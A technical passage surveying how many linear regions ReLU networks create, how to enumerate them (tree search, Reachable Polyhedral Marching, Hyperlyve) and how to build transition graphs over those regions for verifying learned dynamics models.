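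The theorem doesn't specify K, so it gives a rate of growth but not a number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick estimate the number with a heuristic argument. In a wide random network, the switching hyperplanes have the same distribution of gradients in every layer, so a neuron in a late layer should add about as many regions as one in the first. The total should then be about N^n/n!, the value for one hidden layer. With N = 40 neurons and n = 2 state variables, this predicts roughly 800 regions for every row of the table above, although the maximum rises from 821 to millions.

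Vincent and Schwager's random network, with two state variables and two layers of ten neurons, has 166 regions, which is close to the heuristic's prediction of 200 and far below the upper bound of 3,136. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments even suggest slightly more regions in shallow networks than in deep ones. Depth does affect how much the total number of regions varies between random draws of the weights, since almost every draw gives the same total with one hidden layer but not in deeper networks.

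### Trained networks

Training could in principle find the folding weights. Trained weights depend on a random initialization, so the theorem covers them if they meet its assumptions. But K is not guaranteed to stay moderate during training, so the evidence for trained networks is mostly experimental.

Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits and counted the regions along lines through the 784-dimensional input space. Before training, the number of regions along a line was close to the number of neurons, N. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and always stayed within a small factor of its starting value. They also counted regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space, each through the origin and two training images. They found about N²/2 regions before training and little change over 20 passes through the data.

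An image classifier may not need more regions, so Hanin and Rolnick also tried a task where having many regions helps. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The prediction for 96 neurons is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The number of regions grew as the networks memorised more points, but only by a small factor, and changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights didn't alter this. The exception was the largest set of points, where training essentially failed.

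Qi and colleagues look more closely at that failure. They list every region of small trained networks within a bounded domain and vary the number of randomly labelled points. Harder tasks produce markedly fewer regions, and in the hardest cases the drop often coincides with a failure to separate the classes at all. This seems to contradict Hanin and Rolnick's result, in which more memorisation brought more regions. Both groups find, however, that overloaded networks behave differently, and neither finds region counts near the exponential maximum. Both also use random labels, which are a poor substitute for the smooth functions that a dynamics model usually has to learn.

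*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) connects the density of regions to properties of the weight matrices and suggests that training may implicitly reduce this density. Networks that learn low-dimensional representations tend to have a lower density. The paper leaves open a detailed analysis of how the density changes during training.

The low expected counts apply to networks initialised and trained in the usual way, and a different parameterisation can produce more regions. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2023) restricts the weights so that a network of depth d starts with exactly 2^d regions and keeps them throughout training. On convex functions of one variable, the resulting approximations are several orders of magnitude more accurate than those from ordinary random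 initialisation.

There is less published evidence for dynamics models. Vincent and Schwager trained a network on the time-reversed van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two states. The network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and predicts the state a tenth of a second ahead. Its 248 regions are less than a third of the 800 that the heuristic predicts for random weights, and about 1% of the maximum for this architecture.

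Vincent and Schwager do not discuss why the count is so low. It may be because the state changes little in a tenth of a second, so the function to be learned is close to the identity, which needs only one affine piece. Some boundaries may also lie outside the domain they searched. Network size gives no useful lower limit on the count, since a network of any size with all its weights at zero has a single region. Vincent and Schwager note that no method has proved able to estimate the count accurately without listing the regions.

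### More states

For a fixed number of neurons, the number of regions rises steeply with the number of state variables. One layer of 40 neurons makes at most 41 regions with one state variable, 821 with two, 102,091 with four and 4,598,479 with six. The expected count for deeper random networks also follows N^n/n!, where N is the number of neurons and n the number of state variables, so activation regions have the same exponential growth that limits grids. A grid with N intervals per axis has N^n boxes, and dividing by n! makes the number of regions smaller. With six state variables, one layer of 100 neurons makes at most about 1.3 billion regions, while a grid with 100 intervals per axis has a trillion boxes.

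However, the individual regions stay fairly simple. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all weights, a region has at most 2n neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth, while a box in the interior of a grid has exactly 2n.

In the plane with 40 lines, each line is cut into 40 pieces by the other 39, which makes 1,600 pieces in all. Each piece lies between two regions, so the 821 regions have 3,200/821 ≈ 3.9 neighbours on average, just under the limit of 4. The proof for deep networks removes one neuron at a time and tracks how many regions and faces disappear with it. In experiments with trained networks, the average number of neighbours approached 2n quickly as the networks grew.

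The number of inequalities needed to describe a typical region therefore depends on the number of states and hardly at all on the size of the network. The bound does not limit the number of edges in the abstraction, though, because a state can move to a region far from its own.

### Several time steps

The count so far is for one step. Vincent and Schwager point out that applying a ReLU network T times is the same as applying one network made of T copies end to end. The output layer of each copy and the first layer of the next are both affine, so they merge into one, and the long network has TN hidden neurons. Its activation pattern at a state x₀ is the list of the original network's patterns at x₀, x₁, …, x_{T−1}. A region of the long network is therefore a set of states whose trajectories pass through the same sequence of one-step regions.

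These smaller regions matter if each cell of an abstraction must have a known affine map for several steps at once. An abstraction with one-step edges doesn't need them.

The van der Pol model has 248 regions for one step and 33,946 for ten, about 137 times as many. The ten-step network has 400 neurons, ten times as many as the one-step network. Under the N^n/n! rule with n = 2, that should give 100 times as many regions, so the measured growth is somewhat faster. The theorem behind the rule doesn't apply here, because it assumes that no connections share weights, and the ten-step network consists of ten copies of one network with the same weights.

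Two counts are too few to determine how the number of regions grows. If it grows as a power of T, the exponent is about 2.14, and 20 steps would give roughly 150,000 regions. If it grows by a constant factor per step, the factor is about 1.73, and 20 steps would give roughly 8 million.

In general, the number of regions for S + T steps is at most the number for S steps times the number for T steps, as long as trajectories stay in the domain. The S-step map is affine on each of its regions, so cutting a region where its image crosses the boundaries of the T-step regions leaves at most one convex piece per T-step region. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Local large deviations for linear-region growth in random piecewise-linear networks*, use this bound for coverings by convex polyhedra in any dimension. For the van der Pol model, the bound allows up to 248^10 regions after ten steps, about 9 ×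 10^23, so almost none of the possible sequences of regions occur.

### Stretching and folding

The number of regions can double with every step, as it does for the tent map. This map sends each of its two regions onto the whole interval [0, 1], so the image of each region crosses the boundary at 1/2 and the region splits in two. Each of the four new pieces covers the whole interval after two steps, so it splits as well. The T-step map has exactly 2^T pieces, each of width 1/2^T. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the number of parameters in the corresponding stack of copies grows only in proportion to T. Twenty copies contain 40 neurons, about as many as the van der Pol model has for a single step, and make 1,048,576 regions.

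The doubling needs both stretching and folding. Bu, Zhang and Luo (2020), in *Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks via Topological Entropy*, consider tent maps with other slopes, t(x) = αx up to x = 1/2 and α(1 − x) beyond it. With α = 1, the map folds [0, 1] in half without stretching it. Every state lands in [0, 1/2], where the map leaves it unchanged, so there are two regions for any number of steps. The map f(x) = 2x stretches the whole line without folding it, and has one region for every T because its trajectories never come back across a boundary.

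When a model stretches but its trajectories stay in a bounded domain, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps T. Suppose a straight segment of states has length s, and each step multiplies the length of the segment or its current image by at least λ > 1. After T steps, the image is a bent curve of length at least sλ^T. The T-step map is affine on each region, so it sends the part of the segment in that region to a straight piece, which can't be longer than the diameter D of the domain. The segment must therefore cross at least sλ^T/D regions. For the tent map, λ = 2 and s = D = 1, so this bound is 2^T, which is the exact number of regions.

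In a one-dimensional model that never folds, by contrast, the number of regions grows at most linearly with the number of steps, as N^n/n! would suggest for n = 1. Suppose f is continuous and invertible and its slope changes at k points. The slope of the T-step map can change only at a state whose trajectory reaches one of those k points within the first T steps. Since f is invertible, each point has at most one predecessor at each earlier step, so there are at most kT such states and at most kT + 1 regions.

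The learned van der Pol model is also invertible. Vincent and Schwager verify that it is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. It may stretch parts of the plane, but it never maps two different states to the same point, so it cannot fold the plane as the constructions above do.

With two states, an invertible map can still produce exponential growth, because it can stretch a strip and bend it back beside itself without overlap. The Lozi map, (x, y) → (1 + y − a|x|, bx), has only two regions and is invertible whenever b is not zero, yet it is chaotic for a = 1.7 and b = 0.5. The oscillator gives a better reason to expect slow growth. It is a continuous-time system with two states, so its trajectories cannot cross, which prevents chaos. A model that copies it closely is therefore unlikely to keep stretching and bending the same part of the plane. But the model is only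 an approximation and moves in discrete steps, so its ten-step count remains the best direct evidence.

Exponential growth does not require slopes of exactly 2. Bu and colleagues relate the growth to topological entropy, a measure of how complicated a system's trajectories are. For a one-dimensional map with finitely many rising and falling stretches, let c(T) be the number of such stretches in the T-step map. The entropy h is the limit of log₂ c(T) / T, and c(T) is at least 2^(hT). The T-step map has at least as many regions as stretches, so it also has at least 2^(hT) regions. A tent map with slope α has zero entropy if α is at most 1, and entropy log₂ α if α is between 1 and 2. A tent map with slope 1.9 therefore has at least 1.9^20, or about 376,000, regions after 20 steps.

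Özkan and Hirsch study the case where the slopes change at random from step to step. A peak slightly below 1 leaves the image of a piece a little short of the end of the interval. Later steps magnify this gap until the image may miss the next peak, in which case the piece doesn't split. With little noise, this takes many steps. For any growth factor c below 2, if the noise is small enough, the number of pieces after n steps eventually stays above c^n.

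This does not contradict an experiment by Hanin and Rolnick in which noise destroyed most of the pieces of a deep sawtooth network built from the same map. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all weights and biases, which could move the peaks anywhere. Özkan and Hirsch keep every peak at or below 1 and let the noise be as small as their argument needs.

Training a better model does not stop the number of regions from growing if the system is chaotic. Bu and colleagues use a theorem that any continuous map close enough to f has entropy almost as high as f's, or higher. The logistic map 4x(1 − x) has entropy 1, like the tent map. A ReLU model that maps [0, 1] into itself and is accurate enough to have entropy of at least 0.9 has at least 2^18 = 262,144 regions over 20 steps, whatever its architecture and however few regions it has over one step.

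## Finding every region of a given network

Building a graph over activation regions requires a complete list of the regions, with the inequalities and affine map of each. Even counting the regions is intractable in theory, but the fastest current program lists thousands per second. Making sure that rounding errors haven't caused it to miss a region may be harder than listing them quickly.

### Why counting is hard

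Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's regions is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where any proposed solution is quick to check. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P. Few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist.

The proof relies on a known result that it is #P-hard to count the ways to draw an arrow on every edge of a graph so that the arrows never form a loop. For any graph, the proof builds a network with one state variable for each vertex and one neuron, ReLU(xᵤ − xᵥ), for each edge. Each region of this network fixes which end of every edge has the larger value, so it corresponds to exactly one loop-free choice of arrows. For example, a triangle has three edges and eight ways to draw the arrows. Two of these form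 a loop, so its network has six regions.

With more layers, even approximating the number of regions can be hard. For definitions R3 to R6, which depend only on the function, Stargalla and colleagues show that deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is NP-hard. They turn a logical formula into a network whose output has a bump near each assignment that makes the formula true and is zero elsewhere. If no such assignment exists, the function is zero everywhere and has one region. With three or more hidden layers and n inputs, approximating the number of regions within any factor smaller than 2^n + 1 is NP-hard.

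These approximation results do not cover activation regions. Deciding whether a network has more than one activation region is trivial, because it does whenever some first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight. Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm could estimate the number of activation regions.

These results concern the worst case, and the hard cases need many state variables. In the graph construction, n grows with the graph. If n and the number of layers are fixed, the maximum number of regions is polynomial in the number of neurons, so a program can list them all in polynomial time. But the degree of the polynomial increases with n. Stargalla and colleagues point to a result that, for R3 to R6 and at least two hidden layers, nearly rules out an algorithm whose running time has an exponent independent of n. A model with two states is therefore a reasonable target despite the worst case,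 but the polynomial bound gives little reassurance about a model with ten.

### Searching a tree of neurons

The simplest way to list the regions is to try all 2^N activation patterns and solve linear programs for each. The van der Pol model has 40 neurons, so this means checking about a trillion patterns to find 248 regions. Nearly all of this work is unnecessary, because if no input produces a given combination of activations in the first few neurons, every pattern that begins with that combination can be ruled out at once.

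A depth-first search avoids testing every activation pattern by fixing one neuron at a time as active or inactive. It starts with the whole domain and takes the neurons in layer order, so that for the current polyhedron, each new neuron's boundary is a single hyperplane. If the hyperplane cuts the polyhedron, the search explores one side fully, then the other. If it doesn't, only one side contains a full-dimensional set, and the search discards the other branch. Each polyhedron that remains after all N neurons are fixed is an activation region.

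To check whether a polyhedron is full-dimensional, one can look for the largest ball inside it. If its inequalities are aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, the linear program is to

maximize r subject to aᵢ·x + ‖aᵢ‖ r ≤ bᵢ for every i,

where x is the centre of the ball and r its radius. The polyhedron has an interior exactly when the maximum r is positive. The centre is useful again at the next neuron. Whichever side of the new hyperplane it lies on is certain to be full-dimensional, so only the other side needs a linear program.

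In the six-neuron network from earlier, the first two neurons cut the plane into four quadrants. The third adds no cut because its boundary is the same line as the second's. The fourth cuts only the upper right quadrant, along the diagonal, and the last two cut nothing. This gives the five regions after at most 21 tests, compared with 64 possible activation patterns.

The saving is much larger for bigger networks. Every polyhedron left after some of the decisions contains at least one region, so a network with M regions never has more than M polyhedra left at any level of the tree. The search therefore needs at most about N × M linear programs, which is 9,920 for the van der Pol model. It also needs little memory, because branches never overlap and the program only has to store the current one.

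A general optimization solver can run much the same search. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that the standard encoding of a ReLU neuron is exact. Let s be the neuron's input, z its output, and l < u valid bounds on s. A binary variable δ records whether the neuron is on, subject to the inequalities z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ uδ and z ≤ s − l(1 − δ). These force z = 0 and s ≤ 0 when δ = 0, and z = s and s ≥ 0 when δ = 1. The solver branches on the δs. At s = 0, δ can take either value, so a program that counts regions this way needs an extra condition to exclude boundary states.

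### Marching from region to region

Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), the algorithm of Vincent and Schwager, doesn't build regions up neuron by neuron. It starts with one complete region and moves to its neighbours:

1. Choose a state inside some region, run the network on it and record the activation pattern.
2. Compute the N inequalities and the affine map that belong to this pattern.
3. Remove duplicate and redundant inequalities. Each one that remains corresponds to a face of the region.
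4. For each face, work out the activation pattern on the other side.
5. Put every new pattern in a queue, take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2. Stop when the queue is empty.

Step 3 requires most of the linear programs, up to one per neuron. Vincent and Schwager reduce their number with a bounding box. An inequality that holds strictly throughout the smallest box containing the region can't define one of the region's faces. This test removes up to 90% of the redundant inequalities. They stress that duplicates must be removed first. If an inequality appears twice, dropping either copy leaves the region unchanged, so testing each inequality against all the others would discard both copies and lose the face.

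In step 4, flipping only the neuron whose boundary is crossed can give the wrong pattern, because other neurons may switch at the same place. In the six-neuron network, the upper left quadrant has pattern 010 110. Flipping only the second neuron to cross the horizontal axis gives 000 110, which requires both y ≤ 0 and −y ≤ 0, so its region has no interior. The correct pattern is 001 001, in which five of the six neurons have flipped.

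Vincent and Schwager prove that a neuron can change state across a face only if its inequality, after scaling, is the same as the face's, or its input is zero throughout the region. In the example, neurons two to five have the inequality −y ≤ 0, and the sixth neuron's input is zero everywhere in the quadrant, so these five are the candidates. The program goes through them in layer order and recomputes each one's input on the other side of the face, using the new states of the earlier layers. The neuron's inequality there is either the reverse of the face's or trivial, which determines its new state.

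The rule works because a neuron's input is continuous. If the input isn't zero at a typical point of the face, it keeps the same sign just across the face. If the input is zero along the whole face, then on each side it is an affine function that is zero there, so it is a multiple of the affine function that defines the face.

Marching reaches every region of a convex domain. A straight line can join states in the interiors of any two regions, and a slight shift keeps it from passing through a corner or an edge where several faces meet. The line then crosses one face at a time, and each crossing is a step that the algorithm takes.

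RPM needs about as much computation as the tree search, at most about N linear programs per region. It must store the patterns it has visited, but a million patterns of a 300-neuron network take less than 40 megabytes, and the inequalities and maps can be saved to disk. RPM also produces a list of neighbours, and it can start anywhere and stop early, for instance as soon as it finds a region with an unsafe output. Vincent and Schwager contrast this with exact methods that process a whole layer at a time and give no result until the last layer is done.

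### Layer by layer, in parallel

RPM is hard to run in parallel because every processor would need to check the same list of visited patterns. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this by combining the march with the tree. Its enumerator is part of a tool that proves control systems stable, but it also works alone. Another paper titled *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version that handled only one hidden layer.

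Hyperlyve starts with the first layer alone and finds its polyhedra by crossing the layer's boundaries from one polyhedron to the next. Inside each of these polyhedra, it does the same with the second layer's boundaries, without crossing the containing polyhedron's own faces. It repeats this for each remaining layer, and the polyhedra from the last layer are the activation regions.

Polyhedra inside different parents never overlap, so each march can run on its own processor with its own list of visited patterns. A march also outputs each polyhedron as soon as it finds it, so another processor can start on the next layer before the march finishes. The flipping rule is simpler too, because within one parent the program flips all the current layer's neurons that share the face's hyperplane, and there are no later-layer states to correct yet.

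Hyperlyve also finds the faces differently. After each crossing, it solves one linear program to find the largest ball that fits inside the new polyhedron. If such a ball exists, the Quickhull algorithm starts from its centre and computes all the polyhedron's faces and corners at once. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that this works better than solving one linear program per neuron when there are few state variables. Quickhull's worst-case running time grows roughly as m^(n/2) for m inequalities in n dimensions, and for larger n they expect linear programs with a bounding box to work better.

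(They define a region as an open connected region, R4, but the program tells regions apart by their activation patterns. The counts below are therefore counts of activation regions.)

### How fast the programs are

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with RPM and with Gaines and Bi's tool Relucent, which also moves from region to neighbouring region. All three ran on a 64-core AMD EPYC 7763 processor with up to 128 GB of memory and a one-hour limit per run. The times are averages in seconds and exclude start-up and compilation.

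| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 77.6 |
| Lorenz Lyapunov | 3 | 48 | 8,222 | wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
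| SIS6 Lyapunov | 6 | 24 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940.2 |

The paper's headline speed-up of more than 150 times comes from comparing Hyperlyve with Relucent on ACAS Xu, a network that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Hyperlyve is 44 times faster than RPM on the same network. Some of this speed-up must come from using many cores, since Vincent and Schwager ran RPM on a single core and say only that it could be made parallel. The benchmark has no single-core times for Hyperlyve, so it doesn't show how much the algorithm itself contributes. One of the older tools is faster on the three networks with fewer than a thousand regions.

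The results for large networks matter more for finite abstractions. Hyperlyve listed the 6.4 million regions of Rejoin, a controller with eight inputs, in under 16 minutes, or about 6,800 regions per second. At that rate, listing the 1.3 billion regions that one layer of 100 neurons can make with six state variables would take a little over two days. If each region has 12 inequalities, its inequalities and affine map come to 126 numbers, or about a kilobyte, so the full list would take more than a terabyte to store.

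Most of the networks in the table are controllers or Lyapunov functions (functions that decrease along every trajectory and so prove stability), not dynamics models. The algorithms work the same way for a dynamics model, but the number of regions may be very different. The number also depends on the domain. The LunarLander network has 128 neurons and eight inputs but only 734 regions, which suggests either a very simple function or a small domain. For a finite abstraction, the domain has to cover every state that the model might visit.

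For dynamics models, the published times come from RPM on older computers. Vincent and Schwager needed 16 minutes on a 2013 laptop for a computation over all 33,946 regions of the ten-step van der Pol model. An aircraft taxiing model that chains three networks took 44 hours for 93,298 regions, or about 1.7 seconds per region. In the ACAS Xu benchmark, RPM took about nine milliseconds per region. Both the computers and the networks differed between these runs, and each additional neuron adds an inequality to test in every region.

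### Rounding errors and missing regions

All these programs can give wrong results because floating-point numbers have limited precision. RPM's two wrong results in the table are for Lyapunov functions, and Yarbrough and colleagues attribute them to the many boundaries that meet at the origin. A Lyapunov function must be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so the network's output must have a corner there. Yarbrough and colleagues guarantee this corner by setting all first-layer biases to zero, which makes every first-layer boundary pass through the origin.

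The redundancy test can fail when many boundaries meet at one point. Suppose that 24 lines cross at the origin of the plane. Each wedge between neighbouring lines has two sides, and the other 22 lines touch it only at the origin, so their inequalities are redundant. When the test drops one of these inequalities and maximizes its left-hand side, the maximum exactly equals the right-hand side. A small rounding error can then make the redundant inequality look like a face, and the march crosses into a region that doesn't exist.

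Hyperlyve is less prone to this error because it tests each new polyhedron after crossing a face. A false face leads to a polyhedron with no interior, which it discards. So many boundaries will rarely meet at one point in dynamics models with ordinary biases, but they always will in a model trained without biases.

The test for an interior creates the opposite problem. Hyperlyve discards every polyhedron whose largest inscribed ball has a radius of at most some small tolerance ε, so it discards real regions that are very thin. The paper's proof that the enumeration is complete doesn't account for this cutoff. Discarding a thin region in an early layer also loses all the regions that later layers would have created inside it. And because the march doesn't continue through a discarded polyhedron, it can miss regions beyond it. With one state variable, it misses everything on the far side, though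 with more it can usually get there by another route.

Missing a thin region doesn't matter for a plot or a count, but it can matter for a safety proof, because a trajectory through that region may have no matching path in the graph.

Because f is continuous, discarding a thin region causes only a limited error. No ball of radius greater than ε fits inside a discarded region, so each of its states lies within ε of its boundary. Suppose the region across that boundary is on the list and f stretches distances by at most a factor of s. Then the missing state's successor lies within sε of a successor that the graph accounts for. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and s = 10, the error is at most 10⁻⁵, which is small but enough to put a successor on the wrong side of a cell boundary. Enlarging every cell by ε and every image by sε before looking for overlaps makes the graph sound again. This repair fails if several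 thin regions lie side by side and all of them are missing.

A simpler precaution is to keep every polyhedron that might be nonempty. An extra cell, even an empty one, can add edges to the graph but never removes any. A tree search can loosen all inequalities slightly and drop a branch only if the loosened version is still clearly infeasible. This keeps some unnecessary cells, perhaps a great many where boundaries lie close together.

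### Checking the list in exact arithmetic

The strongest remedy for rounding errors is to prove with exact arithmetic that the list of regions is complete. Weights stored as floating-point numbers are exact fractions, so a program can compute the inequalities of any activation pattern exactly. The fractions get longer with each layer, but Stargalla and colleagues prove that their length grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

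Gokavarapu also describes how to check the linear programs. If the inequalities Ax ≤ b have no solution, there are multipliers y ≥ 0 such that yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives 0 ≤ yᵀb, which contradicts yᵀb < 0. In one of Gokavarapu's examples, the inequalities are z₁ ≤ 1/8, z₂ ≤ 1/8 and z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1/3. With all multipliers equal to 1, they add up to 0 ≤ −1/12. An ordinary solver can look for the multipliers in floating point. A much simpler program then converts them to fractions and checks them exactly, so nobody has to trust the solver. At most n + 1 multipliers need to be nonzero, so a proof with two state variables needs at most three inequalities.

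Gokavarapu developed these certificates to verify safety properties, but they also suit the tree search, which can save the multipliers that justify dropping each branch. Some dropped branches still contain states, such as the set where y ≤ 0 and −y ≤ 0, but no state satisfies all their inequalities strictly. To prove this, it is enough for the sum to come to 0 ≤ 0, provided it leaves out trivial inequalities in which x doesn't appear. If every branch ends in a listed region or a checked certificate, the list is complete.

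The march needs a different certificate, which Gokavarapu also provides. An inequality is redundant if some combination of the others, with multipliers of zero or more, has the same left-hand side and a right-hand side that is no larger. A checker would verify this for every inequality that RPM removed, and confirm that the pattern across each remaining face is on the list. Together with the straight-line argument, passing these checks proves that no region is missing.

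Neither RPM nor Hyperlyve produces such certificates, and both would need up to one per neuron for every region. For the van der Pol model, that is about 10,000 small calculations with fractions, which a laptop could do easily. Rejoin would need more than 3 billion, so at that scale the practical choice is to keep the doubtful polyhedra.

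## Transitions between regions

The regions are the nodes of the graph, and an edge from one region to another means that some state in the first moves into the second. One linear program per ordered pair of regions determines exactly whether the edge exists. Even if every edge is correct, the graph can contain paths that no trajectory follows, and for some models it allows every sequence of regions.

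### Exact dynamics without an exact graph

Although the model's dynamics on each activation region are exact, the abstraction may not be, because its graph can contain paths that no trajectory follows. The earlier example f(x) = x + 1/2 is a single known affine map, and every edge in its graph belongs to some state. Yet the graph has a path that never leaves the first box, though every trajectory leaves it. Such paths arise because the states that enter a cell need not be the ones that leave it by a particular edge.

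Ding and colleagues require a bisimulation, meaning that if one state of cell C moves to cell D, every state of C does. The graph's paths are then exactly the routes that trajectories take. Since a dynamics model gives each state one successor, every cell of a bisimulation has exactly one outgoing edge. Activation regions rarely satisfy this, because the model usually sends the states of one region to several different regions.

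The van der Pol model suggests how inexact such a graph can be. The ten-step model has 33,946 regions, one for each sequence of ten regions that its trajectories follow, leaving aside any trajectories that run along region boundaries. If each of the graph's 248 nodes had just two outgoing edges, the graph would have 248 × 2⁹ = 126,976 paths of ten nodes, and no trajectory would follow almost three quarters of them.

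Pola and Di Benedetto (2012), in *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, build graphs that start from the regions of a PWA system, and they prove that the distance between system and graph is at most the diameter of the largest cell. Knowing the affine maps exactly doesn't lower this bound, because a node still specifies only which cell the state is in. The bound is weak when the regions are very large, as they can be in a nearly affine model.

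### One linear program per edge

Let region Pᵢ be the set of states with Aᵢx ≤ bᵢ, and let f(x) = Cᵢx + dᵢ there. The graph needs an edge from Pᵢ to Pⱼ exactly when some x satisfies

Aᵢx ≤ bᵢ and Aⱼ(Cᵢx + dᵢ) ≤ bⱼ.

Both conditions are linear in x, so we can answer the question by solving a linear program with n unknowns. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) defines neural network verification in the same form, as deciding whether an input set X contains an x with f(x) in an output set Y. In general, a solver may have to try many combinations of on and off neurons, but inside Pᵢ the combination is already fixed.

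The test is exact. If the program finds an x, that state makes the move, and running the network on x confirms it. If no x exists, a certificate like Gokavarapu's can prove it. The graph stays sound despite rounding errors if it includes every edge that a checked certificate doesn't rule out.

Interval bounds on a box can include transitions that never occur, though they don't miss any that do. For the earlier network that computes |x|, interval arithmetic on the box [−1, 1] gives too wide a range, so the grid method draws an edge to the box [1.5, 2], though no state moves there. The network maps each of the activation regions [−1, 0] and [0, 1] onto [0, 1], so the linear program finds no such edge.

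The test also extends to a model with a known error bound. If the true successor differs from f(x) by at most ε in each coordinate, the test adds an unknown vector w with entries between −ε and ε, and replaces Cᵢx + dᵢ with Cᵢx + dᵢ + w. The test is still one linear program, now with 2n unknowns. The resulting edges cover every move the true system can make inside the domain.

### When the image itself is needed

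The edge test does not compute the image of Pᵢ, the polyhedron of all its successors. Checking whether every state of Pᵢ moves into Pⱼ does not require the image either. The check maximizes a·(Cᵢx + dᵢ) over Pᵢ for each inequality a·y ≤ β of Pⱼ and tests whether the maximum is at most β. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) describes this as keeping the image implicit, as a polytope and an affine map.

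An implicit image is harder to use when we need to check whether it contains another set. A program that computes the reachable set step by step needs this check to detect when the set has stopped growing, by testing whether the new images lie inside the old ones. Sadraddini and Tedrake note that checking exactly whether one implicit image contains another is computationally hard in general. If the larger set is given by explicit inequalities, the check reduces to the easy maximizations above.

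If Cᵢ is invertible, the explicit inequalities are cheap. Substituting x = Cᵢ⁻¹(y − dᵢ) into Aᵢx ≤ bᵢ gives

AᵢCᵢ⁻¹y ≤ bᵢ + AᵢCᵢ⁻¹dᵢ,

so the image has as many inequalities as the region. But Cᵢ is singular whenever some hidden layer has fewer neurons on than there are state variables, and it can be singular in other regions too. The six-neuron model F sends its whole lower half-plane to the horizontal axis. A region in which an entire layer is off has a single point as its image.

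For singular maps, the image is a projection, and a program has to eliminate the coordinates of x that y doesn't determine. Vincent and Schwager use block elimination. The classic method is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time. It sorts the inequalities into upper bounds on that variable, lower bounds on it and those that don't involve it. A suitable value for the variable exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, so each pair of a lower and an upper bound gives one new inequality.

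*Accelerating Fourier–Motzkin elimination* (Khanna, 2026) shows how quickly the number of inequalities can grow. Eliminating one variable from m inequalities can leave m²/4. Suppose that a region with six state variables has 12 inequalities and Cᵢ has rank 3, so that three variables must be eliminated. The worst-case count rises from 12 to 36, then 324, then 26,244. Khanna's bound for the final projection implies that 793 inequalities are always enough, so almost all of the 26,244 are redundant. Removing redundant inequalities after every step keeps the intermediate lists short but requires solving more linear programs.

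Tiwary (2008), in *Complexity of Computing the Projection of Polytopes*, proves that computing the inequalities of a projection is NP-hard in general, even if the running time is allowed to grow with the length of the answer. Checking whether a given point lies in the projection takes only one linear program. It therefore helps to pose questions that can be answered by finding one state, as in the edge test.

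For bounded cells with few state variables, a simple alternative is to map the corners. The image of a polytope under an affine map is the convex hull of the images of its corners, even if the map isn't invertible. Yordanov and Belta (2011) compute images this way in *A Formal Verification Approach to the Design of Synthetic Gene Networks*, for models whose parameters vary within known ranges. But a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so the computation grows exponentially with n.

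Images of regions take much less computation in some other piecewise affine systems. In a max-plus-linear system, which can model timetables, each new value is the maximum of several sums. *Tropical Abstractions of Max-Plus-Linear Systems* (2018) uses refined versions of such a system's affine regions as the nodes of a graph. Every inequality defining these regions compares the difference of two variables with a constant, and *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) estimates that computing an image takes about n² operations. This faster method isn't available for ReLU regions because their faces can have any orientation.

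### Billions of pairs

A region can have an edge to itself, so M regions give M² ordered pairs to test. The van der Pol model has 248 regions, which give 61,504 pairs, and the aircraft taxiing model has 93,298 regions, which give about 8.7 billion. At a millisecond per linear program, testing every pair would take about a minute for the van der Pol model and about 100 days for the taxiing model.

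If the regions are small, bounding boxes rule out most pairs without a linear program for each pair. Each region needs two boxes, the smallest one containing the region and the smallest one containing its image. Each side of a box is the largest or smallest value of one coordinate, so the two boxes take 4n linear programs per region, or 746,384 in total for the taxiing model. If the image box of Pᵢ doesn't touch the box of Pⱼ, there is no edge from Pᵢ to Pⱼ. Checking this takes only a few comparisons of numbers, and sorting the boxes first avoids most of those. A linear program still decides every remaining pair, so the boxes add no false edges. If the domain is a box, the image boxes also show exactly which regions have states that leave it.

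Searching through adjacent regions can further reduce the number of tests. The image of a region is convex, so the closed regions it touches are connected through shared faces. The search runs the network on one state of Pᵢ and looks up the region that contains the successor. It then tests whether the image touches each of that region's neighbours, repeats this for the neighbours of every region that passes, and stops when no new region passes. In two dimensions, a region has at most four neighbours on average, so the number of tests is roughly four times the number of edges.

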